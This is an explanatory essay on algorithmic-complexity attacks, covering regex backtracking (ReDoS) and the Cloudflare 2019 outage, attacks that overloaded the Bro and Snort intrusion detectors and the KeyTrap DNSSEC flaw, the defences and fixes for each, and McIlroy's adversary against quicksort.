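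For each letter of the text, the engine may have to update every place in the pattern, and a longer pattern has more places. The time therefore grows at most in proportion to *M* × *N*, where *M* is the length of the pattern and *N* is the length of the text, as *Perl Regular Expression Matching is NP-Hard* explains. Programmers call such engines linear-time because, for a given pattern, doubling the text only doubles the time. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) compares the two methods on a pattern that is slow to match by backtracking. Perl took more than 60 seconds on a text of 29 letters, while Thompson's method took 20 microseconds, which is about 3 million times faster.

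The developers of backtracking engines knew about the worst case. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of research on ReDoS, explains that they accepted it in return for extra features, which are easy to add to such an engine. Both methods are also fast enough for most patterns and most texts.

One of those features is the backreference, which requires a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. It can be used, for example, to find a word that someone has typed twice. Thompson's method keeps track of places in the pattern but not of the text that earlier parts matched, so it cannot check for a repeat. Matching with backreferences is also NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every pattern and text.

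### One new firewall rule

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall checks requests against rules that describe known kinds of attack. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), written by Cloudflare's chief technology officer at the time, gives the company's account of the outage.

At 13:42 UTC, an engineer released a small change to the rules against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page to run in other people's browsers. The first alarm came three minutes later. The new rule was using up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic in every city where Cloudflare had machines. Visitors to its customers' websites got error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

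Some of the staff suspected a new type of attack. By 14:00, the team had traced the problem to the firewall using measurements from a live machine, and had ruled out an attack. At 14:07 they switched the firewall off worldwide, and two minutes later traffic was back to normal.

Cloudflare had released the rule in a trial mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it, so that engineers can count the rule's mistakes before turning it on. A rule in trial mode still has to examine real requests. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, an outside analysis of the outage, lists as one of the causes that trial rules ran on the same machines as the rules in force.

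The overloaded firewall in effect failed closed, because requests could not get past it. The staff ended the outage by turning it off, so that it failed open. For 45 minutes, until they turned it back on at 14:52, requests reached customers' websites without this check, though Cloudflare's other protections kept working. Turning it off was probably the right choice, since the alternative was to keep blocking nearly everyone, but an attacker who knew about it could have sent requests that the firewall would normally have blocked.

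The part of the pattern that caused the trouble amounts to `.*.*=.*`, which matches anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. The first two parts can divide the text between them at any point, like the two runs of spaces in the Python example. Graham-Cumming counted the steps that a backtracking engine takes on short texts. It takes 23 steps for *x=x*, 33 for *x=xx*, 45 for *x=xxx*, and 555 when 20 *x*'s follow the equals sign.

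All four counts fit the formula *k*² + 7*k* + 15, where *k* is the number of *x*'s after the equals sign. For 1,000 *x*'s, the formula gives about a million steps. As before, text that fails to match takes more steps, and 20 *x*'s with no equals sign take 4,067.

This growth is much slower than for `(a+)+b`, which takes a million attempts on 20 letters. It was still enough to bring down the network, because the firewall ran the pattern on a huge volume of ordinary traffic. Inputs that were slow to match were common in that traffic, unlike sets of colliding keys.

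### Why nothing stopped the rule

Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes of the outage, and the bad pattern is the first. A limit on the firewall's processor use would have helped to contain a runaway pattern, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks before the outage, while rewriting part of the firewall to use less processor time. Node.js lost its hash-table protection in a similar way, when someone restored a feature that made the program start faster.

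Cloudflare had tested the rule by sending the firewall a large collection of requests and checking that it blocked the right ones and passed the rest, but the tests did not measure processor use. Measuring their total time would probably not have helped either, because the logs show that they took no longer with the new rule than without it. To catch the problem, Cloudflare would have needed to include texts that were slow to check against this particular pattern.

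Cloudflare released most of its software in stages. A new version ran first at a location that only employees used, then on the traffic of a small group of non-paying customers, then at three further test sites, and finally everywhere. This could take days. Cloudflare skipped these stages for firewall rules, which reached machines worldwide within seconds, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Its engineers had handled 476 rule changes in the previous 60 days, about one every three hours. The change that caused the outage was not urgent, but the procedure allowed immediate worldwide release even for non-urgent changes.

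The outage also slowed the repair. Cloudflare's staff used Cloudflare's own products to log in to their internal systems, and those products were down. Some staff had also lost access because a security feature disabled the accounts of people who rarely used the control panel. They switched off the firewall five minutes after this was proposed. Without a way to switch it off, they would have had to withdraw the rule, which meant running the full build process twice.

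Cloudflare restored the processor limit, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules by hand and planned to move to a linear-time engine by the end of the month. It also decided to release ordinary rule changes in stages, but kept the option of immediate release for attacks in progress. Immediate release can spread a mistake everywhere in seconds as well as a new defence, a tradeoff that Surfing Complexity calls inevitable.

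### How common slow patterns are

Scott Crosby, who co-wrote the hash-flooding paper, proposed ReDoS in 2003. Fifteen years later, Davis and colleagues measured how many patterns were vulnerable to it. They copied the code of 448,402 packages, more than half of those on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. They extracted the patterns and ran three detection programs on each one. Because detectors make mistakes, they then timed each flagged pattern on texts of increasing length and counted it as slow only if a match took more than 10 seconds.

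About 1% of the patterns were slow (3,589 of 349,852 in npm and 704 of 63,352 in PyPI). They appeared in 13,018 npm packages and 705 PyPI packages. For about three quarters of the slow patterns, matching time grew with the square of the input's length. For 6% to 7%, such as `(a+)+b`, it grew exponentially.

These figures leave out patterns that a program assembles while it runs, so the true number is higher. *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), Davis's doctoral dissertation, estimates that up to 10% of patterns are at risk. But not every slow pattern is dangerous. Text from a stranger may never reach it. The longest test texts also had between 100,000 and a million characters, while Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that two common web servers accept only about 8,000 characters in a request header.

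Staicu and Pradel tested live websites, where such limits apply. Among the million most popular sites, they found 2,846 that ran Express, the framework for Node.js. They could not see the sites' code, so they searched popular packages for new flaws and guessed how a website would use those packages. One of the two found 25 flaws in a couple of days, and they built test requests for eight.

The experiment had to show that an attack would work without carrying one out. Early on, a single request seemed to make one site unresponsive for almost a minute, and the researchers wanted to avoid repeating this. They chose five request sizes that caused delays from a tenth of a second to two seconds on their own machines. They sent each site text crafted to cause delays and random text of the same length, several times each. They counted a site as vulnerable if it responded measurably more slowly to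 the crafted text at all five sizes and the gap grew with each increase in size.

By this test, 339 sites, or 12%, were vulnerable, 241 of them because of one flaw in a package that comes with Express. An attacker who found that flaw could have reached many sites, but the package's developers could also protect them all by fixing it.

A Node.js server handles requests one at a time, so one slow match delays every other visitor, as in hash flooding. Staicu and Pradel tested the mildest of the eight flaws by sending 1,000 requests at once to a server they had rented. A request with 4,000 characters took only 5.73 milliseconds of processor time, but when each request was longer than that, other visitors waited up to 20 seconds.

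Even so, Bhuiyan and colleagues know of no public description of a real attack that used ReDoS. The Cloudflare outage and a 2016 outage at the programming site Stack Overflow were both accidents. Attackers may find it easier to send a flood of ordinary traffic. Researchers have demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, including one on the intrusion detector Snort, but most have studied patterns in isolation. Of the 35 papers in the review, seven simulated a complete attack and only one measured what other users would notice.

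This helps to explain why many developers do not take ReDoS warnings seriously. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined about a million automated requests to update packages with ReDoS flaws, made between June 2020 and January 2025, and found that developers had accepted about half. One critic calls ReDoS reports "malicious noise". That is fair when the slow pattern is in a tool that programmers run only on their own files, because they could only harm themselves.

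The severity ratings do little to distinguish the serious cases. Bhuiyan and colleagues attacked ten packages with known flaws on servers they had rented, sending 100 requests a second for ten seconds. A flaw in the package semver, rated 5.3 out of 10, cut the server's capacity to less than a tenth of normal. A flaw in the package charset was rated higher, at 7.5, but barely affected other users.

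### Repairing patterns and limiting the damage

The most direct repair is to rewrite the pattern. For example, `(a+)+b` can be replaced with `a+b`, which accepts the same texts but has no groups to rearrange. Davis and colleagues reported flaws to the developers of 284 packages and described three possible repairs. Of the 48 who had fixed theirs by the time of publication, 35 rewrote the pattern, 15 replaced it with other code and three limited the length of the text, with some doing more than one. All of these repairs worked, whereas three of 37 older repairs had left the flaw in place.

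Complicated patterns are harder to rewrite, because the new version has to match the same texts, and a change that speeds up one pattern may not help another. Graham-Cumming shows this with a notation that makes `.*` match as little text as possible at first. The notation reduces the steps for `.*.*=.*` from 555 to 11, but if the pattern also has to end in a semicolon, the same text takes 5,353 steps with or without it.

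Detection tools can find patterns that need rewriting. The simplest tools look for warning signs, such as one repetition inside another. Davis and colleagues found such signs in more than 80% of the slow patterns, but at least 90% of the patterns with these signs were fast. Programmers who get that many false alarms may stop reading them. Some tools look only for exponential growth, so they miss about 90% of slow patterns and would probably have missed Cloudflare's. Tools that search for slow inputs and time them are more precise but take longer.

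Limiting the length of the text is easy and works well against the milder patterns. Most of the flaws that Staicu and Pradel tested needed tens of thousands of characters to cause a one-second delay, and few legitimate requests are that long. A length limit does little against patterns whose matching time grows exponentially. One flaw they tested needed only 41 characters to cause the same delay, and they estimated that 50 to 60 would keep the processor busy for years. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested a package that limits email addresses to 60 characters, and brought down the server with a 25-character input.

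A time limit works for every pattern, however quickly its matching time grows with the length of the input. Microsoft's .NET has offered one since 2012, while PHP and Perl limit the amount of backtracking instead. The programmer has to choose a limit that stops attacks without cutting off long but legitimate matches, and decide what happens to text that the engine has not finished checking. A security filter can either let that text through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). As with hash flooding, an attacker can also send more requests that each use up the full limit.

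### Remembering failed attempts

Memoization prevents a backtracking engine from repeating work. When an attempt fails, the engine records its position in the pattern and in the text. If it reaches the same pair of positions again, it backtracks immediately, because continuing from there would fail again.

In the seven attempts on *aaa*, the engine checked for a *b* four times at the end of the text, twice after the second letter and once after the first. With memoization it checks once at each place, so three letters need three attempts and 35 letters need 35. The number of combinations of pattern position and text position is at most the length of the pattern times the length of the text, which gives the same kind of limit as Thompson's method.

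Memoization uses memory to record combinations of a place in the pattern and a position in the text. A pattern with 50 places and a text of 100,000 characters have 5 million combinations. Davis and two colleagues proposed in 2021 to record only some of them. Ruby's developers added memoization in version 3.2 the following year but chose to record all of them, which takes more memory. The change added about 1,100 lines of code, or 5% of the size of the existing engine.

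Memoization does not work for patterns with backreferences, because whether an attempt fails then depends on what an earlier part of the pattern matched, as well as on the current positions in the pattern and the input. Ruby 3.2 does not memoize patterns with features like this and offers a time limit for them instead.

### Linear-time engines and who uses them

With a linear-time engine, programmers do not have to find the bad patterns or choose a time limit. One such engine is Google's RE2, which Cox announced as open-source software in *Regular Expression Article #3* (2010). Rust and Go have linear-time engines as standard. Bhuiyan and colleagues, whose survey went up to early 2025, found that other languages have added defences to their older engines.

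| Language | Defence | On by default? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | Linear-time engine | Yes | No backreferences |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Linear-time engine, added to V8 in 2020 | No | Patterns with advanced features still backtrack |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit (2012), linear-time engine (2022) | No | Programmers must choose to use them |
| Ruby | Memoization and time limit (2022) | Memoization only | No memoization for some advanced features |
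| Java | Limited record of earlier results (2016) | Yes | Many slow patterns remain |
| PHP, Perl | Limits on backtracking | Yes | Can stop legitimate matches |
| Python | None | – | Depends on careful programming |

Bhuiyan and colleagues also ran a sample of 1,000 suspect patterns on old and new versions of these engines, with the optional defences turned on. The number of slow patterns fell substantially wherever developers had added a defence. Exponential growth in matching time disappeared in C# and JavaScript but remained for some patterns in Ruby and Java. Some JavaScript patterns with milder growth also stayed slow. Node.js and .NET users who keep the default settings do not get the full benefit.

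When developers move an existing program to a linear-time engine, they have to rewrite patterns with backreferences or leave them on the old engine. The same is true of many patterns that use lookaround, a feature that checks what comes before or after a match without including it. Patterns left on the old engine can still be vulnerable. Staicu and Pradel found a slow pattern with lookaround in a package that recognises mobile phones. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) examines the slow matches that backreferences cause.

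The same pattern can also have different meanings in different engines. An earlier study by Davis and others, cited by Bhuiyan and colleagues, compared eight languages and found differences in meaning or speed for 25% of patterns. In a security filter, a small difference in meaning could result in a missed detection instead of an overload.

The guarantee limits only how time grows with the length of the text, but time also depends on the pattern. A short pattern that matches exactly 1,000 repetitions of something can require the engine to track thousands of positions, which takes time and memory. The risk is smaller when only the programmer writes patterns, because an attacker then controls just the text.

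When Bhuiyan and colleagues replaced the standard engines with RE2 in their server tests, the share of other users' requests that timed out during an attack fell from 75% to none for semgrep, a code-scanning tool, and from 72% to 14% for black, a program that tidies Python code. They could not complete the test for a third package, part of the web framework Django, because RE2 ran out of memory for its internal calculations.

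### Slow patterns in software that runs AI models

Much AI software is written in Python, the language in the table without a built-in defence. In May 2025, the developers of vLLM, which runs language models and had the hash collisions in its cache, reported a pattern whose matching time could grow exponentially. The pattern recognised tool calls, the parts of a model's output that trigger a program or a lookup. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), an attacker could use it to slow down the service severely or make it unavailable. vLLM's *Security Advisories* rates the flaw as moderate. It affected versions from 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.9.0.

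This pattern checks the model's output, so an attacker would have to get the model to produce the text that is slow to match. Limiting the length of users' requests would not necessarily prevent that, because a short request can lead to a long answer.

GitLab's *GHSA-j828-28rj-hfhp* (2025) lists several more slow patterns found in a review of vLLM's code, including one in another tool-call reader and one in the code that receives chat requests. Version 0.9.0 fixed these too, but the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entry for them until June 2026, when Tenable's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) listed them with a medium severity. Operators who relied on that catalogue to decide when to update would have learned of these flaws about a year after the fix.

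## Security checks that could be overloaded: Bro, Snort and DNSSEC

An attacker who slows down a security check may deprive people of protection as well as a service. Researchers demonstrated this on two programs that watch networks for intruders, Bro in 2003 and Snort in 2006. In 2024, another group published a related flaw in DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that protects internet addresses from forgery. All three were vulnerable because they were thorough. Bro recorded every port that an outside address had tried, Snort tried every way to match a rule, and the DNSSEC standard required trying every key that might fit.

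### Bro's port-scan detector

Bro reads a copy of a network's traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. One part looks for port scans, in which someone tries many numbered entry points, or ports, to see which respond. Bro kept each combination of outside address and port in a hash table. Its hash function was so simple that Crosby and Wallach could calculate colliding combinations directly, without the half-hour search that Perl had required. They could produce 65,536 packets with any given hash value.

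For the tests, Bro ran on a 450 MHz machine and only tracked port scans. A working installation would have had other tasks too, and so less spare capacity. In the first test, Bro read saved packets at its own pace.

| | Ordinary packets | Colliding packets |
|---|---|---|
| Total processor time for about 65,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.50 minutes |
| Part of that time spent on the hash table | 0.02 minutes | 43.78 minutes |
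| Packets processed per second | about 1,200 | 24 |

The colliding packets took 52 times as long to process, and nearly all the extra time was spent on the hash table. Perl's slowdown was far larger, at more than 3,000 times, but Perl's test had no deadline, while a network monitor has to keep up with live traffic.

This copy of Bro was already easy to overload, because 1,200 packets a second is only about 400 kb/s. With colliding packets, an attacker needed 16 kb/s, less than a dial-up modem could carry. Bro would have taken 1.6 hours to analyse an hour of traffic at that rate, compared with three minutes if the packets had not collided.

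### Backlog, dropping and recovery

In the live tests, a laptop sent packets to Bro over an otherwise idle network. At 16 kb/s, about 40 packets arrived each second, and Bro could not process them that fast. It fell behind, recovered and fell behind again:

1. Each packet takes longer to process than the gap before the next one. Unread packets collect in the operating system's queue, so Bro is reading traffic that is more and more out of date.
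2. The queue fills up, and the operating system discards new packets. Bro works through its backlog while nearly all the incoming traffic is lost.
3. Bro catches up and the losses stop. But the list of colliding entries is now longer, so the next delay is worse.

The cycle arises because Bro waits for a reply to a packet and adds an entry to the table only if none comes. The colliding entries therefore start to slow it down some time after the packets arrive. Bro normally waits five minutes, but Crosby and Wallach shortened this to 30 seconds to save time. They expected the normal setting to produce longer and larger swings, with ten times as many events waiting.

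With attack traffic at 16 kb/s, Bro began to drop packets within seven minutes and lost 31% of them overall. When the researchers sent the packets in an order that made each search longer, the loss rose to 71% with no increase in bandwidth. At ten times the bandwidth, without that ordering, Bro began to drop packets within 30 seconds and lost 78% overall.

Loss rates such as 71% are averages. While Bro was clearing a backlog, it missed almost every packet that arrived. Bro reads only a copy of the traffic, so the packets it misses still reach their destinations, and an intrusion during such a period would leave no trace in its records. If the packets were queued instead of dropped, Bro would at least raise an alarm eventually, though perhaps too late to stop the intrusion.

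Bro could also stall while enlarging its hash table, because it checked again for duplicates as it moved each entry. Enlarging the table took 4 minutes with about 32,000 colliding entries and 20 minutes with twice as many. Crosby and Wallach thought an attacker would find these stalls hard to exploit, because outsiders cannot tell when they happen. To fix the table, they proposed universal hashing, which makes the collisions unpredictable.

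### Snort's repeated searches

Three years later, Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, overloaded Snort, an open-source intrusion detector with a claimed 150,000 active users. They exploited backtracking, which also makes some regular expressions slow. A Snort rule is a series of searches that must all succeed, such as one for a certain word and then one for a file type somewhere after it. When a later search fails, Snort backtracks through the series.

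For a rule with *k* searches that can match in many places, the work can grow with the *k*th power of the packet's length. With four such searches, a packet twice as long takes up to 16 times the work. Snort also joins related packets before checking them, which helps it find attacks split across packets but can also make the slowdown worse. In one test, joining two attack packets made processing almost 16 times slower.

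Snort took an average of 20.6 seconds to process a gigabyte of ordinary traffic. A gigabyte of packets aimed at one of its email rules took 30.9 million seconds, or nearly a year, 1.5 million times as long. The researchers attacked seven rules in detail, and even the least affected ran 884 times slower than average. About 8% of Snort's 3,812 rules were vulnerable to some degree.

Smith and colleagues repaired Snort with memoization, a method that Ruby's developers later added to their regular expression engine. The repaired Snort skips any search that has already failed from the same position, and each rule still matches the same packets.

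They illustrated the saving with an invented rule and a packet of about 50 characters. Snort originally performed 43 searches on the packet, and memoization reduced this to 13. Splitting the rule into parts that could be checked independently then reduced it to 9, and skipping searches that could only find matches covered by an earlier search reduced it to 5.

With all these changes, Snort processed the attacks on the seven rules only 4 to 8.5 times slower than average traffic. The attack on the email rule took 126 seconds per gigabyte, slightly less than the 133 seconds for ordinary email. Memoization increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1%.

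The researchers then tested whether the slowdown would hide a real intrusion. They sent 300 copies of an attack used by Nimda, a computer worm from 2001, starting one every second. Other machines supplied 10 Mb/s of background traffic.

| Traffic used to slow Snort down | Intrusions detected by the original Snort |
|---|---|
| None | 300 of 300 |
| 0.4 kb/s | 220 of 300 |
| 1.6 kb/s | 6 of 300 |
| 2.4 kb/s | 4 of 300 |
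| 4.0 kb/s | 0 of 300 |

With memoization, Snort detected all 300 under the strongest of these attacks. The 4 kb/s of attack traffic that had disabled the original Snort was 0.04% of the background traffic. The only signs of trouble were high processor use and an occasional port scan warning, so an operator who looked only at the alarms would have noticed little wrong.

Other researchers had proposed stopping any check that ran too long, or restarting the detector. Smith and colleagues objected that this leaves gaps in detection. An attacker who can make a check run too long can choose when the gaps occur. Memoization avoids these gaps because Snort still completes every check.

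Snort's developers adopted the repair. GCVE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists versions before 2.6.1 as vulnerable to "CPU consumption and detection outage". But memoization only stops Snort from repeating searches within a rule. In preliminary work, Smith and colleagues slowed Snort by up to 1,000 times with a different attack, which made it check many rules a few times each. They wrote that it was unclear how to find every such weakness in a program.

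### How DNSSEC checks an answer

Snort's developers could repair their own program without anyone else's agreement. DNSSEC is a shared standard, and many organisations write software that follows it.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, which programs called resolvers look up for users. Without signatures, someone who gets a resolver to accept a false answer can send its users to the wrong machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records and publishes public keys, which resolvers use to check the signatures. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that about 31% of web clients worldwide used resolvers that made these checks in December 2023.

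A domain can have several keys, for instance while its owner is replacing an old one. Each signature therefore carries a key tag, a 16-bit number that helps the resolver pick the right key. The tag comes from a simple sum over the key's data and has only 65,536 possible values, so two keys can have the same tag. The standard required resolvers to try every key with a matching tag until one worked. It also recommended trying every signature before rejecting an answer.

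These rules kept domains reachable when their owners made mistakes, because if one key was out of date or one signature was broken, another could still work. The rules follow Postel's law, a principle of internet design that programs should be strict about what they send and tolerant of what they receive. *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable*, an article from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, points out that Jon Postel later qualified the principle by advising designers to expect packets "designed to have the worst possible effect".

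### KeyTrap

Heftrig and colleagues described a group of attacks, which they named KeyTrap, that use these rules against resolvers. If a domain has many keys with the same tag and many invalid signatures, the resolver tries every key with every signature before giving up. The number of checks is the number of keys multiplied by the number of signatures.

The main test used 582 keys and 340 signatures, which makes 197,880 checks for a single answer. Unbound, a widely used resolver, needed about a millisecond per check, so all of them should take a little over three minutes. It took 176 seconds when Unbound made only one attempt. In its normal configuration, Unbound retried five times, and the delay grew to 17 minutes.

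| Resolver | Delay after one malicious answer | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Knot | 51 seconds | Accepted at most 126 keys |
| PowerDNS | 170 seconds | – |
| Stubby | 184 seconds | – |
| Akamai CacheServe | 186 seconds | – |
| Unbound | 1,014 seconds | Retried the lookup five times |
| BIND 9 | 58,632 seconds (over 16 hours) | Slow method of choosing the next key |

Knot's limit on keys was accidental protection. Its developers regarded the limit as a bug and removed it in the version that fixed KeyTrap.

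Unbound used about 811,500 processor instructions for an ordinary signed lookup and about 1.7 trillion for the malicious one, an amplification factor of about 2 million. The attacker did little work, because making invalid signatures requires no real cryptography.

The delays in the table are for a resolver running on one processor core. A resolver with several cores could keep answering some requests, but more malicious lookups could occupy the other cores too. In a two-hour test of Unbound on four cores, an attack averaging one request every seven seconds left 99.999% of ordinary requests unanswered. Heftrig and colleagues judged that rate too low for a rate limit to block. Most resolvers also stopped returning stored answers, because the same part of the program handled those and the signature checks.

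A 1999 version of the standard introduced the requirement to try every key, and BIND's code had done so since at least August 2000. A 2013 document also recommended trying every signature. Some engineers had worried about keys with the same tag, and a bachelor's student had looked for an attack, but nobody had demonstrated a serious one before KeyTrap. *LAPRAD* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to look for such flaws. The tool reached the KeyTrap attack in seven prompts, though the paper appeared after KeyTrap was public.

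Experience with real domains would not have revealed the danger. The researchers examined the million most popular domains and found only two with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys.

### Limits that the researchers broke

Heftrig and colleagues reported KeyTrap privately in November 2023. A group of 31 developers, operators and standards experts worked on fixes until February 2024, while the researchers attacked each proposal.

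The first patches limited how many signature checks could fail in one lookup. Akamai, a company that makes resolver software, allowed 32 failures. The researchers spread the checks over many lookups, each within the limit, and stalled the resolver with 150 requests a second.

BIND's developers then tried making the resolver give up after a single failure. This stopped the original attack, but resolvers also compare a domain's keys with hashes published by its parent domain, such as .org. The researchers supplied many keys and many hashes to multiply these comparisons instead. At ten attack requests a second, the repaired BIND lost more than 72% of ordinary requests.

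Akamai added a limit of four keys with the same tag, which stopped the attack on hashes and would have affected none of the million popular domains. The researchers then attacked with answers that contained hundreds of valid signatures. Every check succeeded, so the limit on failures never applied. At four attack requests a second, the resolver lost over 90% of ordinary requests.

The earlier limits counted only failed checks, but successful checks use processor time too. The first patch to withstand all the attacks also capped successful checks, at eight for the kind of request used in the last attack. With this patch, the resolver lost no ordinary requests, even when it received more than ten attack requests a second.

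Two of the repairs also contained programming mistakes. Knot's limit did not work as intended, so the resolver still lost over 60% of ordinary requests when it received ten attack requests a second. A version of BIND crashed after about 70 seconds of testing. The developers corrected both mistakes.

The finished repairs greatly reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In a repaired copy of Unbound, a malicious lookup could still use as much processing as eight ordinary ones, though that is far below the earlier factor of 2 million.

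### What the limits cost

Cloudflare's *Remediating new DNSSEC resource exhaustion vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that the company's public resolver returns an error when a lookup exceeds its limits, so it fails closed. If it failed open, an attacker could overload it to get a forged address accepted.

Cloudflare capped the signature checks for each set of records and for each lookup. It also capped hash calculations because of a second DNSSEC flaw, which became public on the same day as KeyTrap. The flaw is that a resolver may have to calculate many hashes to check a proof that a name does not exist. *Attacking with Something That Does Not Exist* (2024) found that adding a salt, extra data included in each hash, increased the load by 30%, an effect the original vulnerability report had overlooked.

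Strict limits also block some legitimate domains. Cloudflare already had stricter limits than most before KeyTrap, and often received complaints about failed lookups. Petr Špaček, a BIND developer, described a similar problem soon after the February 2024 release. BIND's new limit of 16 successful checks and one failure per message broke lookups for a site belonging to Debian, a software project, because half of the site's signatures were faulty. The site had no keys with the same tag, and the old rules had tolerated its faulty signatures.

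Špaček also calculated how much protection the limits gave. His computer could check about 2,000 signatures a second, so at 16 checks per lookup, 125 malicious lookups a second would keep one processor core fully busy. BIND's developers therefore moved the checks, or in some versions all lookups of names BIND had not stored, to separate threads so that other work could continue. In their tests, an attack could still halve the rate at which BIND returned stored answers, but could not reduce it much further.

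Heftrig, Schulmann and Waidner (October 2024) judged the repairs sufficient to prevent serious attacks but less suitable as a long-term solution. *Protocol Fixes for KeyTrap Vulnerabilities* (2024), by the same group, reports that the attack could still put a heavy load on some repaired resolvers. Developers had also chosen different limits, and domain owners had no way to find them out, so a domain could work with one resolver and fail with another.

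The limits were still causing trouble in July 2025. In a mailing-list discussion among DNS engineers, John Levine (2025) quoted Philip Homburg's report that resolvers had lowered the limits so far that lookups often exceeded them just after a restart, when the resolver had no stored answers. Levine accepted this but asked why the discussion focused on keys with the same tag when resolvers had a dozen other limits.

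### Flaws in code and flaws in a standard

A flaw in code is a mistake in one program, and its developers can usually fix it with an update. In October 2025, ISC's *Resource exhaustion via malformed DNSKEY handling* (2025) announced that certain malformed keys could overload its BIND software. ISC withdrew its first fix because it caused a new problem, but released another within weeks. In 2026, Unbound had a more dangerous flaw, a memory error that a malicious domain could trigger, possibly letting an attacker run code on the machine. The Hacker News' *Critical Unbound DNSSEC Validator Flaw Could Allow RCE* (2026) reported that version 1.26.1 fixed it.

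KeyTrap was a flaw in the standard itself. ATHENE's *KeyTrap*, a summary from the German research centre where the discoverers work, states that every resolver that followed the standard was vulnerable. A backup resolver from a different developer would have given an operator some protection against the BIND and Unbound flaws, but not against KeyTrap. Testing whether a program followed the standard would not have helped either, because a vulnerable program would have passed.

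BIND had both kinds of flaw. The standard accounts for the roughly three minutes that several resolvers spent on the checks. The rest of BIND's 16 hours came from its own code, which went through all the keys again each time it chose the next one. A better way to choose keys would have cut the delay by a factor of about 300, but the resolver would still have been unusable for minutes.

To fix KeyTrap, developers had to make their resolvers violate the standard. ATHENE expects a revised standard to make them compliant again, but people who run domains and people who write resolvers would both have to agree to it. Heftrig and colleagues proposed recommending that resolvers try every key instead of requiring it. They also suggested a minimum number of checks that every resolver would perform, so that domain owners would know what they could rely on. A larger change would introduce a new type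 of key record, each with a number unique within its domain. Resolvers and domains would have to support both types during the changeover.

The draft *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs, March 2025) proposed ruling out shared tags. Levine asked whether resolvers would then have to reject a domain as soon as they saw two keys with the same tag, since keys occasionally share a tag by chance. The draft expired that September.

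Standards can also conflict in ways that are hard to notice when reading them separately. DNSSEC's rules are spread over dozens of documents. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of ten of them and used software to check 23 security properties, six of which did not hold. Two of the new flaws they found could make domains unavailable. A third could make a resolver accept forged addresses for some domains and mark them as authentic, which is a missed detection.

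The forgery was possible because one standards document set an upper limit on a number in each signature, while another relied on that number without setting a lower limit. The tested versions of all four major resolvers with the affected feature lacked the lower limit. Unbound still blocked the basic form of the attack because it rechecked the result before using it. All four developers have released fixes, and Zhang and colleagues have proposed changes to four of the standards documents.

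## Programs that search for worst-case inputs

Researchers found most of the worst-case inputs described so far by studying a program's code or a standard. Others have written programs that search for such inputs. These programs differ mainly in the information they need about the target. One of the earliest, published in 1999, needed neither source code nor running times.

### A comparison routine that defeats quicksort

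Quicksort, a common method of sorting a list, picks one item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. It puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then sorts each side in the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, each round roughly halves the lists, and sorting *n* items takes about *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and the total is *n*(*n*−1)/2 comparisons, as with colliding keys in a hash table.

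Many versions of quicksort choose the pivot by a fixed rule. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) points out that their speed depends on whether the data is "random enough", so slow inputs must exist. McIlroy's *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) showed how to produce such inputs for almost any version.

The method relies on the fact that a general-purpose sort does not read the items itself. To make it work on names, dates or anything else, the programmer supplies a comparison routine, which takes two items and reports which is smaller. McIlroy wrote a routine that starts with every item's value undecided and follows three rules:

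- If both items are undecided, it gives one of them the lowest unused value.
- If only one is undecided, it reports that the other is smaller.
- If both have values, it compares the values.

In this example, a quicksort sorts seven items, A to G. Its pivot is the middle item, or the one just left of the middle if the number of items is even. We assume for now that the routine always gives the value to the pivot.

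| Items left | Pivot and its value | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G | D = 1 | 6 |
| A B C E F G | C = 2 | 5 |
| A B E F G | E = 3 | 4 |
| A B F G | B = 4 | 3 |
| A F G | F = 5 | 2 |
| A G | A = 6 | 1 |

G gets the last value, 7, so the finished list is 6, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7. This list fits all the routine's answers, because each undecided item ended up larger than the items that already had values. The same quicksort will therefore make the same 21 comparisons if someone gives it the finished list later. It needs only 10 comparisons for the numbers 1 to 7 in order. With 1,023 items, the numbers are 522,753 and 8,194.

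The routine has to guess which item is the pivot. When quicksort compares two undecided items, the routine gives a value to the one that was left undecided in the most recent comparison, if either was. The pivot takes part in every comparison of a round, so it gets a value no later than the second comparison between undecided items. At most two items therefore get values while quicksort divides the list, and nearly all the others end up on the larger side.

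McIlroy tested the routine on the sorting programs supplied with several systems. Digital Unix's program took *n*²/4 comparisons, or 25 million for 10,000 items, where a simple quicksort takes about 160,000 on a random list. Irix's program chose its pivots more carefully, using the median of three items, but did no better. Finding that median made the routine assign values to two items, the pivot and one smaller item, so each round still removed only those two items. A version by Jon Bentley looked at more items before choosing a pivot and took about a third as many comparisons, but the number still grew with the square of the list's length.

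The routine is specific to quicksort. Against insertion sort, another common method, it produced the easiest possible list.

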